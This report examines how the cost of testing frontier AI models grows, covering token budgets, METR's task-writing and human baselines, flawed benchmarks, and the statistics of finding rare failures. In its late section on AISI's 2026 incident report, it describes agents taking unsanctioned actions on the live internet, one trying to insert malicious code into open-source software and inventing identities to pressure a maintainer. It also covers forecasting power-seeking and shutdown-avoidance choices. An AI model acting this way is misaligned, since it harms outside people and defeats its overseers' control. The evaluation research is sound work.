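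The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. The estimated factor was 5.3 for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5), and 11.7 for a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). It was 4.7 for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but that estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its interval of 0.7 to 32 is compatible with no fall.

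Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold because they concern different models. Suppose today's best model costs $100 to run on a benchmark. A year later, another model can match its score for $10 to $20. The best model at that point scores higher, but it costs $300 to $1,800 to run because it is larger or reasons at greater length.

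Testers have to pay to run the new frontier model they are evaluating. They can't substitute a cheaper model that matches last year's best score, because its behaviour reveals little about the new one. Falling prices for a given level of capability make it cheaper to rerun old comparisons or use an older model as a grader, but they don't directly reduce the cost of a release evaluation.

Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs, so the price fall they found already includes changes in the number of tokens. Dividing AISI's token growth by that fall would count those changes twice. Much of the fall also comes from switching to a different model. For both reasons, the resulting yearly factor of 0.4 to 1.6 would not be good evidence that computing costs are roughly flat.

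Growth in spending on the longest task should be calculated using the yearly fall in the newest model's price per token. Gundlach and colleagues say that prices per token have generally declined, but they don't give a rate for the newest models. A cautious guess is 30% a year, the estimate they use for how fast the hardware cost of a given amount of computing falls. If the newest models' token prices fell only that fast, spending on the longest task would rise by a factor of 3.0 to 5.6 a year.

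| Measure | Yearly growth | Exponent if horizons grow eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the longest task, from AISI's power law | 4.3 to 8 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| The same in money, if token prices follow hardware | 3.0 to 5.6 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Cost of the best model on an unchanged benchmark, from Gundlach and colleagues | 3 to 18 | 0.5 to 1.4 |

The last row deserves the least weight because only five to seven models per benchmark set a record in the period. Models that reason at length before answering also arrived during it, which greatly increased the tokens used per question, and such a large increase may not happen every year. Multiplying this row by the token growth would be as wrong as dividing by the price fall, since this row also already includes changes in token use.

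### What whole benchmarks cost

HAL, a leaderboard by Kapoor and colleagues, is one of the few large evaluations with a published cost. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, and each used about 115,000 tokens. Spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours.

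The bill covers only one attempt at each task for each configuration. Hugging Face's survey of evaluation costs, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), estimates that running each task eight times would raise the bill to about $320,000. Repeated runs matter because agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% if it has to succeed in all eight.

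Costs also vary widely with the model and the scaffold. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found that one task from SWE-bench Verified cost from $0.08 to $32 on HAL. Spending more did not reliably produce a better result. In a comparison by Hugging Face, one agent scored 40% on a web-browsing benchmark for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171.

Even the $320,000 version of HAL costs less than 1% as much as training a frontier model, which Hugging Face puts at $50 million to $100 million. Universities and independent testers have a harder time finding the money than the companies that train these models.

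The dollar cost of a single evaluation has not obviously grown. In 2022 HELM, a broad test of language models built at Stanford, cost between $85 and $10,926 per model in fees. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for grading. Testers have kept costs down partly by testing fewer things. PaperBench has only 20 tasks, whereas HELM used a great many short questions for each model.

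*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) also uses fewer, longer tasks. It runs each of four agents five times on each problem, with a budget of 100 million tokens per session, and covers only fourteen problems because of the cost. The 280 sessions could use 28 billion tokens, about eleven times as many as HAL in about one-eightieth as many runs. The Last Ones goes further and has just one long task. With so few tasks, the result depends heavily on which ones the testers chose. Flat spending on tests like these therefore gives only a lower bound on the growth exponent.

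Testers can save some computation by ending hopeless attempts early. McFadyen and colleagues used another model to detect repetition and stop an attempt after three equivalent answers in a row. On mathematics, medicine and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsuccessful attempts ended this way before reaching the token budget. On TerminalBench, more than a third of unsuccessful attempts used the whole budget, so the saving was smaller.

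Irregular proposes another way to choose a budget, based on the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, then falls, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong failures. The lowest point shows what a task would cost an attacker who wants value for money. It is less informative about a government or criminal group that needs to succeed only once and can afford to overspend.

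Splitting one long attempt into several short ones is another option, and it would also save calendar time because the short attempts can run at the same time. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting worked well for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. On FrontierMath and the two software benchmarks, it helped only slightly, and only near the largest budgets. Newer models gained less from it, and on FrontierMath the three newest of the six models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

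### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

The remaining way to reduce computing is to use fewer tasks, which works very well for static tests, in which a model only answers questions. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. The underlying paper, *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), is slightly more cautious. It finds that a tenth of the examples gives nearly the same results, and that a 400-fold cut still sorts models into the same small groups.

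Static tests can shrink this much because they start with far more questions than a ranking needs. The precision of a score depends mainly on how many questions remain, and hardly at all on how many there were at the start. Researchers cut MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 and could still estimate scores with an error of about 2%. Careful selection also helps, since 100 questions chosen at random would give a typical error of up to 5 percentage points.

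An agent benchmark may have only 50 tasks, so a 140-fold cut would leave less than one. Its tasks also overlap less. In the eight benchmarks Ndzomga studied, the average correlation between two tasks, across agents, ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, so success on one task predicts little about success on another. The scaffold also adds variation, because a task that is easy for a model with one set of tools may be hard with another.

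Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks of middling difficulty are the most useful for telling agents apart. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that solve it. This product is 0.25 when half of them succeed and 0.09 when one in ten does. The filter removes 44% to 70% of tasks, which makes a test about 2 to 3 times shorter. Hugging Face gives the reduction as 2 to 3.5 times.

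The shortened tests preserved rankings much better than scores. Even in the hardest check, where the agents used a scaffold that had played no part in choosing the tasks, the best selection method ranked 90% of pairs of agents correctly. Predictions of scores explained 90% of the variation in the easiest check but 65% in the hardest.

A correct ranking is enough for someone choosing between two products, but it doesn't show whether any of the models is safe, since all or none of them may be dangerous. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how often it can do a particular harmful thing, which a ranking doesn't measure.

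The tasks that Ndzomga's filter discards are also some of the most important for safety. A task that almost no earlier agent could do contributes little to a ranking, but a new model's first success on it may be the earliest sign of a dangerous ability. Similarly, almost every agent may pass a simple test of refusing a harmful request, but a failure would be alarming. When choosing which tasks to keep, *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a study of ten agent benchmarks, therefore treats estimating an agent's success rate and finding its failures early as separate goals.

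Forecasting results could save more computing than shortening evaluations. AISI is developing methods to predict performance at high budgets from runs with smaller budgets, and it is trying to define a minimum budget beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. In its hacking tests, success rates rose steadily with each doubling of the token budget, which suggests that average success rates may be predictable. Predicting which unsolved task a model will solve next is harder, and some of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget passed 10 million tokens. Until such forecasts are reliable, a tester who wants to show that a model can't do a long task has to run long attempts that fail. METR already checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens.

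## Expert labour for writing tasks and measuring people

AISI paid about $10 for an average model run on its hacking tasks. If a skilled person is paid $100 an hour, one attempt at an eight-hour task costs $800, and testers need several attempts to learn how long the task takes people. They also have to pay someone to write the task and someone else to check it. They can reuse the task and the human times with each new model until models master the task.

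### How testers make a long task

In early 2024 METR paid outsiders to write tasks for it. METR's *Bounty*, whose terms have since lapsed, describes the work in some detail:

1. Someone proposes an idea. METR wanted tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, and preferably more than 20.
2. The author writes a specification, which covers the instructions, the files the model will get, the steps to a solution and the method of scoring.
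3. The author builds the task as a program that sets up a virtual computer and, if possible, scores the result automatically.
4. A second person, who knows nothing about the solution, works through the whole task and logs their progress every half hour. This exposes ambiguous instructions, missing files and accidental shortcuts.
5. The author documents the task with a walkthrough, a scoring guide and at least five examples of finished work of varying quality.

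METR paid $200 for a good specification. For a finished task it paid three times the cost of hiring someone to do it, so a ten-hour task at $100 an hour earned $3,000. It expected checking to be a substantial fraction of the labour, because a model can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a bug in the scoring program.

The next step is the human baseline, a measurement of how long skilled people take and how well they do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper that introduced the time horizon, describes how METR measured this. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same software environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens and audio so that staff could check for cheating.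 The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which stops one very slow person from dominating the result. If one person takes 4 hours and another takes 16, the task counts as 8 hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be 10.

METR collected 286 successful baselines on its longer tasks from 460 to 558 attempts, depending on which ones count, a success rate of 51% to 62%. On the longest tasks the rate was often below half. Attempts failed partly because the pay scheme made it profitable to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the people by the method they use for models, it came to only about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying for up to 8 hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low. But leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who succeed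 are often the faster ones.

### What thirty tasks cost

The cost of measuring people on a set of tasks is

cost = tasks × successful baselines per task × hours × hourly pay ÷ share of attempts that succeed

METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an undated job notice, lists a base rate of $100 an hour. Each person who succeeds at a task also gets a bonus of $50 for every hour the task takes on average, and the fastest gets another $100 for each of those hours.

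Suppose testers want two successful baselines per task, half of all attempts succeed, and failed attempts last as long as successful ones. For 30 tasks of 8 hours, the formula gives 30 × 2 × 8 × $100 ÷ 0.5, or $96,000. For 30 tasks of 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work, it gives $1.92 million. The table adds the bonuses and the cost of writing the tasks at METR's 2024 rate.

| | 30 tasks of 8 hours | 30 tasks of 160 hours |
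|---|---|---|
| Human attempts | 120 | 120 |
| Hours of expert work | 960 | 19,200 |
| Base pay | $96,000 | $1.92 million |
| Bonuses | $48,000 | $0.96 million |
| Writing the tasks | $72,000 | $1.44 million |
| Total | $216,000 | $4.32 million |

Tasks 20 times as long cost 20 times as much, so the growth exponent is 1. The exponent is higher if people fail more often on longer tasks. If only a quarter of attempts at the 160-hour tasks succeeded, base pay would be 40 times as high as for the short tasks, and the exponent would be about 1.2.

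The assumptions fit what METR has spent so far. Its baselines for the first version of the suite took 2,529 hours, which would cost about $253,000 at $100 an hour. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, said the baselines for the main group of tasks cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. He said creating tasks was still the most expensive and difficult part. The table's figure for writing is therefore probably too low, perhaps because it is a price for outsiders and leaves out the time METR's own staff spend finding, reviewing and repairing tasks. Rein expected baselines to become pretty expensive once tasks take weeks or months, and he was unsure whether METR could keep measuring time horizons that long.

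Four million dollars is not much for a company that trains frontier models, though it is a lot for a non-profit. Calendar time and people may be scarcer than money. The 19,200 hours of expert work in the second column are about ten years' work for one person. Testers can spread them over 120 people, but each attempt still takes four weeks, and extra staff can't shorten an attempt without changing the task. This work can, however, be done before the model exists.

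Reusing a suite across models lowers the cost per model but doesn't change how fast that cost grows. If horizons grow eightfold in a year, a suite that is only just hard enough this year needs tasks eight times as long next year, and measuring people on them costs eight times as much. The computing needed, counted in tokens, grows at a similar rate, but tokens get cheaper and expert time does not. METR mentions in its job notice that it had recently raised the pay.

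Testers can also save money by choosing tasks with cheaper human baselines. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that very few of their tasks punish a single mistake, partly to keep down the cost of these baselines. Real work is often less forgiving, so this choice makes the test less realistic.

### METR's suite

METR needed longer tasks quickly, so in January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It removed 15 tasks, revised 53 and added 73 from a collection it already had, once they had passed quality checks. METR made most of the changes to existing tasks because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or models could easily cheat. Finished tasks still need upkeep, since METR had removed or revised 40% of the original 170 in less than a year.

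The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured human times fell from 6 to 5. METR estimated the times for the other 26. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report in The Decoder, puts the number of tasks in the suite that take people 16 hours or more at only 5.

The extra tasks improved the measurements for a while. The new suite lowered the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated and in need of even longer tasks.

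In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR staff member reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to distinguish a model that can do a day's work from one that can do a week's. The staff member doubted that colleagues could write similar tasks fast enough to measure models through the end of the year.

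If METR had kept measuring people on every long task, its baselining labour would have grown with task length. Instead, the number of long tasks on which it measured people fell slightly while horizons grew several-fold. An exponent calculated from that record would be roughly zero, but this is only a lower bound because the results also became less precise over that period.

METR again relied on estimated times for the longer tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, according to Newsroom America. For the update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations, to test whether they could take over some of the writing. Its staff found none of the evaluations useful. This is one organisation's judgement of 2026 models, but it means that testers can't yet rely on models for the hardest part of the labour.

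More money does not quickly produce more experts either. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). Most of the people who can write and check tasks at the frontier of AI research are people AI companies also want to hire.

### Errors that experts miss

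Hiring experts doesn't guarantee a sound test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by specialists, each with an answer that a program can check. In June 2026 its publisher, Epoch AI, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Programming benchmarks have similar trouble. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that people had already checked. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The share of flawed problems in the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that models failed, but it is at least about 16%, since the 138 problems made up 27.6% of the set. OpenAI also found about 30% of tasks to be flawed in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark of the same kind.

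Flaws like these matter more as models improve, because they cause a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose that 10 tasks in 100 are broken and reject every correct answer. A model that solves half of the sound tasks fails 45 of them, so broken tasks make up 18% of its failures. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails only four or five, and broken tasks make up 69% of its failures. The tester would think the second model had reached its limit, when most of its failures came from broken tasks.

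Checking therefore has to become more thorough as models approach the top of a test, even if nobody adds a task. It also becomes harder, because a reviewer can spot a wrong answer to a school problem at once but may have to solve a research-level problem themselves, which few people can do. Kwa and colleagues found a related effect when people graded fixes to METR's own software. Scores from the staff who maintained the code had correlations of 88% to 91%, compared with only 50% to 60% for hired contractors. The contractors also took 8 minutes to grade each attempt, while the maintainers took 3.5.

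Strong models can help find errors in tasks, because a problem that they all fail in the same way is worth checking. This is roughly how OpenAI chose what to audit. The method only catches errors that make a model look worse, so testers have to find unintended shortcuts, which make a model look better, some other way.

### Answers that a machine can check

Testers can avoid some of this labour by choosing tasks whose answers a machine can check without an expert's answer key. Formal mathematics is the clearest case. If a model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, a program checks every step, so a thousand-page proof needs no more human judgement than a one-page proof. An expert still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. The effort this takes depends on how complicated the statement is, and a short statement can have a very long proof.

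Rebuilding an existing program works in a similar way. The original program gives the correct output for any input, like the reference model in chip verification. Nobody has to write a solution, and there are plenty of large programs to choose from. METR reported in April 2026 that models had reimplemented a 16,000-line codebase on MirrorCode, a benchmark of this kind that Epoch AI developed with METR. A human team would have needed weeks to provide a baseline for that task, but scoring the model doesn't require one.

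For tests like these, the exponent for scoring labour could be close to zero. But they cover only precisely specified work, which is also the work models do best. The METR staff member who wrote about Claude Opus 4.6 thought that agents could already do some extremely well-specified software tasks that would take people more than a hundred hours, when the measured horizon on METR's suite was about 12 hours. A developer who relied on such tests would get a good idea of what a model can do under ideal conditions but might badly overestimate what it can do elsewhere. Naam argues that benchmarks in general have this problem, because mechanical scoring selects for clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work.

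Even in programming, automatic scoring misses a lot. In an August 2025 study, METR found that models often produced code that scored well but wasn't ready for use because of problems with test coverage, formatting and quality. Someone who knows the project has to check for these problems in every attempt. Each check takes minutes rather than hours, so the labour of grading probably grows more slowly than the length of the task.

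Overestimating a model matters less when the aim is to rule out a danger. A model that can't do a perfectly specified harmful task is unlikely to manage a messier version. Machine-checkable tests are therefore more useful for showing that a model is still weak than for showing what a strong one would do in practice.

An open research problem doesn't even need a known answer. It takes no work to write, models can't have memorised the solution, and success is impressive whatever the human baseline would have been. Failure is much harder to interpret, since people have failed too. Once solved, a problem can't be reused, and specialists have to check the solution unless it comes with a formal proof.

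Contests to beat a standing record avoid some of these difficulties. METR's *Expenditure Horizon*, from July 2026, proposes a measure of how well an agent optimises something, and illustrates it with the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model. A contest like this gives partial credit, and people have already produced the human results to compare against, at their own expense. There are few such contests, and a good result in one may not carry over to other kinds of research.

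### Doing without measured human times

Even when a machine does the scoring, testers who want to express the result as a time horizon need to know how long the task takes people. An expert can estimate that in a few minutes or hours, however long the task is, which removes most of the growth in expert labour. METR has used such estimates for most of its long tasks.

Random errors in the time estimates largely cancel out over many tasks, but a shared bias does not. Such a bias is easy to introduce because the time a task takes depends heavily on who does it. When METR gave contractors some jobs from its own software project, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One job took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Estimates will therefore differ greatly depending on whether the estimator has a maintainer or a contractor in mind.

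Kwa and colleagues may have found an example. On SWE-bench Verified, where task lengths were estimated, the time horizon appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own suite. One explanation they offer is that the estimators assumed an engineer familiar with the code and underestimated the time for the easiest tasks most. That would make weak models look weaker than they were and exaggerate later progress. A bias of that size would also halve any growth exponent based on the horizon, because the same growth in effort would be divided over twice as many doublings of capability.

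Even measured human times are an imperfect guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This gives some support for continuing to use human time on long tasks, but part of the linear trend depends on estimates, because most of the long tasks in the data have no measured times.

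Testers can also do without human times and instead compare the new model with an old one on the same tasks. This saves the weeks people would have spent on baselines, and a machine can often do the scoring. It works well when the new model is no better than one whose risks are already understood, because the capability part of the earlier safety case then largely carries over. When the new model is clearly better, as frontier releases usually are, the comparison, like any other ranking, can't show whether the model is dangerous.

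### Whether tasks must keep getting longer

All of these costs depend on the assumption that a more capable model needs a longer test, which Planned Obsolescence gives a reason to doubt. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller pieces that different people work on. If long projects are mostly collections of tasks lasting a few weeks, a model that reliably does 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some copies managing the others.

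In that case testers would need few tasks longer than about 80 hours. On the assumptions above, 30 such tasks would cost about $2.2 million, ten times as much as the 8-hour suite, and the cost would then stop growing with capability. The measured horizon would also no longer be meaningful as a scale, because it could jump from weeks to years without the model learning much.

The staff member doubts that the division would fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project in ways they never write down, and splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. Testers would still need some very long tasks to find out whether a model can plan and divide a large project, and those tasks are among the hardest to specify precisely or score by machine.

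## The number of trials needed to find rare failures

Thirty long tasks, run a few times each, can give a fair idea of what a model can do, but they will almost certainly miss a harmful action that the model takes once in 10,000 runs. Testers need many more trials to find such an action, or to show that it is rare enough to tolerate.

### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 in 1,000, that chance is 90% for 100 trials and 37% for 1,000 trials, so seeing no failures in either case would be weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

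For a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, testers look for the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. Ruling out a failure rate of p therefore takes about 3/p trials without a failure. If one trial fails, ruling out the same rate takes over 50% more trials in total.

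| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if all are clean | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

At $10 a run, 3,000 runs cost $30,000 and 3 million cost $30 million. The larger sum is a substantial fraction of the cost of training a frontier model, and it would pay for testing only one kind of failure in one kind of task.

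### Why complexity drops out

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

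This calculation does not include the program's size. A complex program probably contains more faults, so it is more likely to fail the test, but a program of a thousand lines needs as many hours without failure as one of a million lines to support the same claim. Testers can shorten static tests so much for the same reason. Random trials also avoid the explosion in the number of states that worried chip engineers, but they only put an upper bound on the failure rate and may never find a particular fault.

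If the tolerable failure rate stays fixed, the number of trials needed has a growth exponent of 0. But if testers want a separate assurance for each use of a model, a model with more uses needs more trials. Drug regulators have a similar problem with patients of different ages, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies within such subgroups. If testers divide 3,000 clean trials equally among ten uses, each use has only 300, and the upper bound on the failure rate for each is 1% instead of 0.1%.

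Rarer failures take more testing to find, even when engineers fix faults as they find them. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold, while total testing time rose 11.7-fold. Testing time therefore grew roughly as reliability to the power 1.9. Returns diminish because frequent faults show up early and the remaining ones are rarer. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

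Prior knowledge can reduce the number of trials needed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts who have seen no failures should use everything they know, because a deliberately cautious bound can lead to bad decisions. A developer might reasonably expect a new model to resemble a predecessor with a good record. Littlewood and Strigini accept the principle but find that it doesn't help much at very high reliability. In their example, someone who wants to conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

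A good record with earlier products is weak support for such a belief. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good releases, that chance is 92%. Even this holds only if the new product is of the same kind as the old ones, which is doubtful for a much more capable model.

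AI testers have a big advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow engineers to test more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system. Calendar time is therefore less of an obstacle for AI testers than the cost of computing.

### How capability changes the tolerable rate

Capability can increase the number of trials needed by raising the reliability a model must have, even though complexity doesn't determine that number. For example, according to Littlewood and Strigini, the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion hours implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. With ten times as many aircraft, regulators would need a rate of one in 10 billion hours to keep the chance at 10%, and demonstrating that rate would take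 ten times as much testing.

For an AI model, let U be the number of times people will use it, H the harm from one failure and L the total expected harm that the developer will accept. The tolerable failure rate is L/(U × H), and the number of clean trials is

n ≈ 3 × U × H / L

Suppose a developer will accept one failure in 10 million uses. Showing with 95% confidence that a model meets this limit takes about 30 million trials without a failure. If the next model gets ten times the use and each failure does twice the harm, keeping the total expected harm the same takes about 600 million. If use grows as capability to the power u, and harm per failure as capability to the power h, the number of trials grows as capability to the power u + h. Neither u nor h is easy to measure, but a low total would require both to be small, and popular models already process billions of queries a day.

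The formula is too strict for ordinary mistakes. If a wrong answer wastes five minutes of someone's time, a developer can weigh that against the benefit of that one use, however many users there are. Total exposure matters for failures so harmful that society can tolerate only a few of them, no matter how many people benefit. Testing before release may never be enough for these failures. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a tester who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees n trials without a failure should expect only an even chance that the next n uses will also be free of failures.

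### Longer tasks

Capability also increases the length of the tasks people give to a model. If an agent has a probability q of making a serious mistake at each step, and mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one mistake in k steps is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one mistake is about 1% over 100 steps and 63% over 10,000 steps. To keep that chance at 1% over 10,000 steps, the agent would have to make a mistake only about once in a million steps.

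About 300 runs without a failure would show that the failure rate per task is below 1%, however long the task. But the total number of steps grows with the length of the task, from 30,000 for 300 runs of 100 steps to 3 million for 300 runs of 10,000 steps. Testing the steps of the longer task separately would take just as many, because a 1% failure rate over 10,000 steps is about one failure per million steps, and ruling that out also takes 3 million steps without a failure. Separate tests would also miss failures that develop over the course of a run.

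The total tokens used in testing equal the number of runs times the tokens per run. On software and hacking tasks, the tokens needed for a successful run grow as task length to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tasks become eight times as long, and the tolerable failure rate per task halves because each task has more serious consequences, testers need twice as many runs, each using 4.3 to 8 times as many tokens. The total then rises 9- to 16-fold, which means it grows as task length to a power of 1.0 to 1.3. If the tolerable failure rate per task stayed the same, that power would be 0.7 to 1.0, as it is for a single run.

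### What 122 runs can show

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case in which failures were common enough to count. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst of these, an agent tried to slip malicious code into open-source software and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

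Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. The conditions were unusual, so this is not an estimate for ordinary use. AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. It had also misconfigured some tasks, which made them look to the agent as if they couldn't be solved by permitted means, when in fact they could.

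If all 122 runs had been clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 2.4%, or about 1 in 41. A developer who expected a million runs under the same conditions could not have ruled out unsanctioned actions in 24,000 of them. If the true rate were 8.2%, a test of only six runs would miss the problem 60% of the time.

The overall rate also combines models with very different results. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, a rate of 21% with an interval of about 10% to 36%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took them in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs, or about nine runs each. Nine runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, so the exercise doesn't show that these models were safer than Mythos 5.

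Even these intervals are too narrow, because the runs were not fully independent. AISI found that later agents used instructions and accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Failures were also clustered within runs, and most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. For a given average number of harmful actions, clustering makes a long task more likely to have none, so the formula for independent steps can overestimate the chance of at least one, although a cluster can do more damage than an isolated mistake.

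The worst behaviour is the hardest to measure. Counting the attempt to corrupt the open-source project as one event in 122 runs gives an interval for its rate of about 0.02% to 4.5%, with the upper end more than 200 times the lower.

### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

The rule of three is expensive partly because it uses so little information from each trial, only whether the model failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request nearly every time and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering it. The method has four steps:

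1. Take a sample of queries, for example 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a poison gas.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful text.
3. Convert the ten highest probabilities into scores, using score = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the number of queries.
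4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

A straight line on this scale means −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a 1 in a million chance of success, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two-thirds. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous query in 10,000 would have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about a 1 in 60 chance.

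Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. Their forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten.

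The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. The average absolute error was still below 0.02, because most of the probabilities were tiny.

The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. Jones and colleagues varied the instructions that set the model's role, such as sales or medical assistant. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They acknowledge that a model's answers to these questions may not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

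How much testing the method saves depends on how testers measure the elicitation probabilities. Calculating the probability of one fixed text takes a single pass through the model. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries takes as many answers as trying 100,000 queries once each, though testers could reduce that number by stopping early on queries that look harmless. An agent can do harm in many different ways over a long task, so testers couldn't measure the risk by calculating the probability of one text. They would have to repeat whole runs, and might need hundreds from each of the most dangerous starting points.

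The forecasts also assume that the ten most dangerous test queries are a good guide to even rarer ones. Jones and colleagues tested this over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating over six. They think the method could do this, but they lacked the resources to check.

### When use differs from testing

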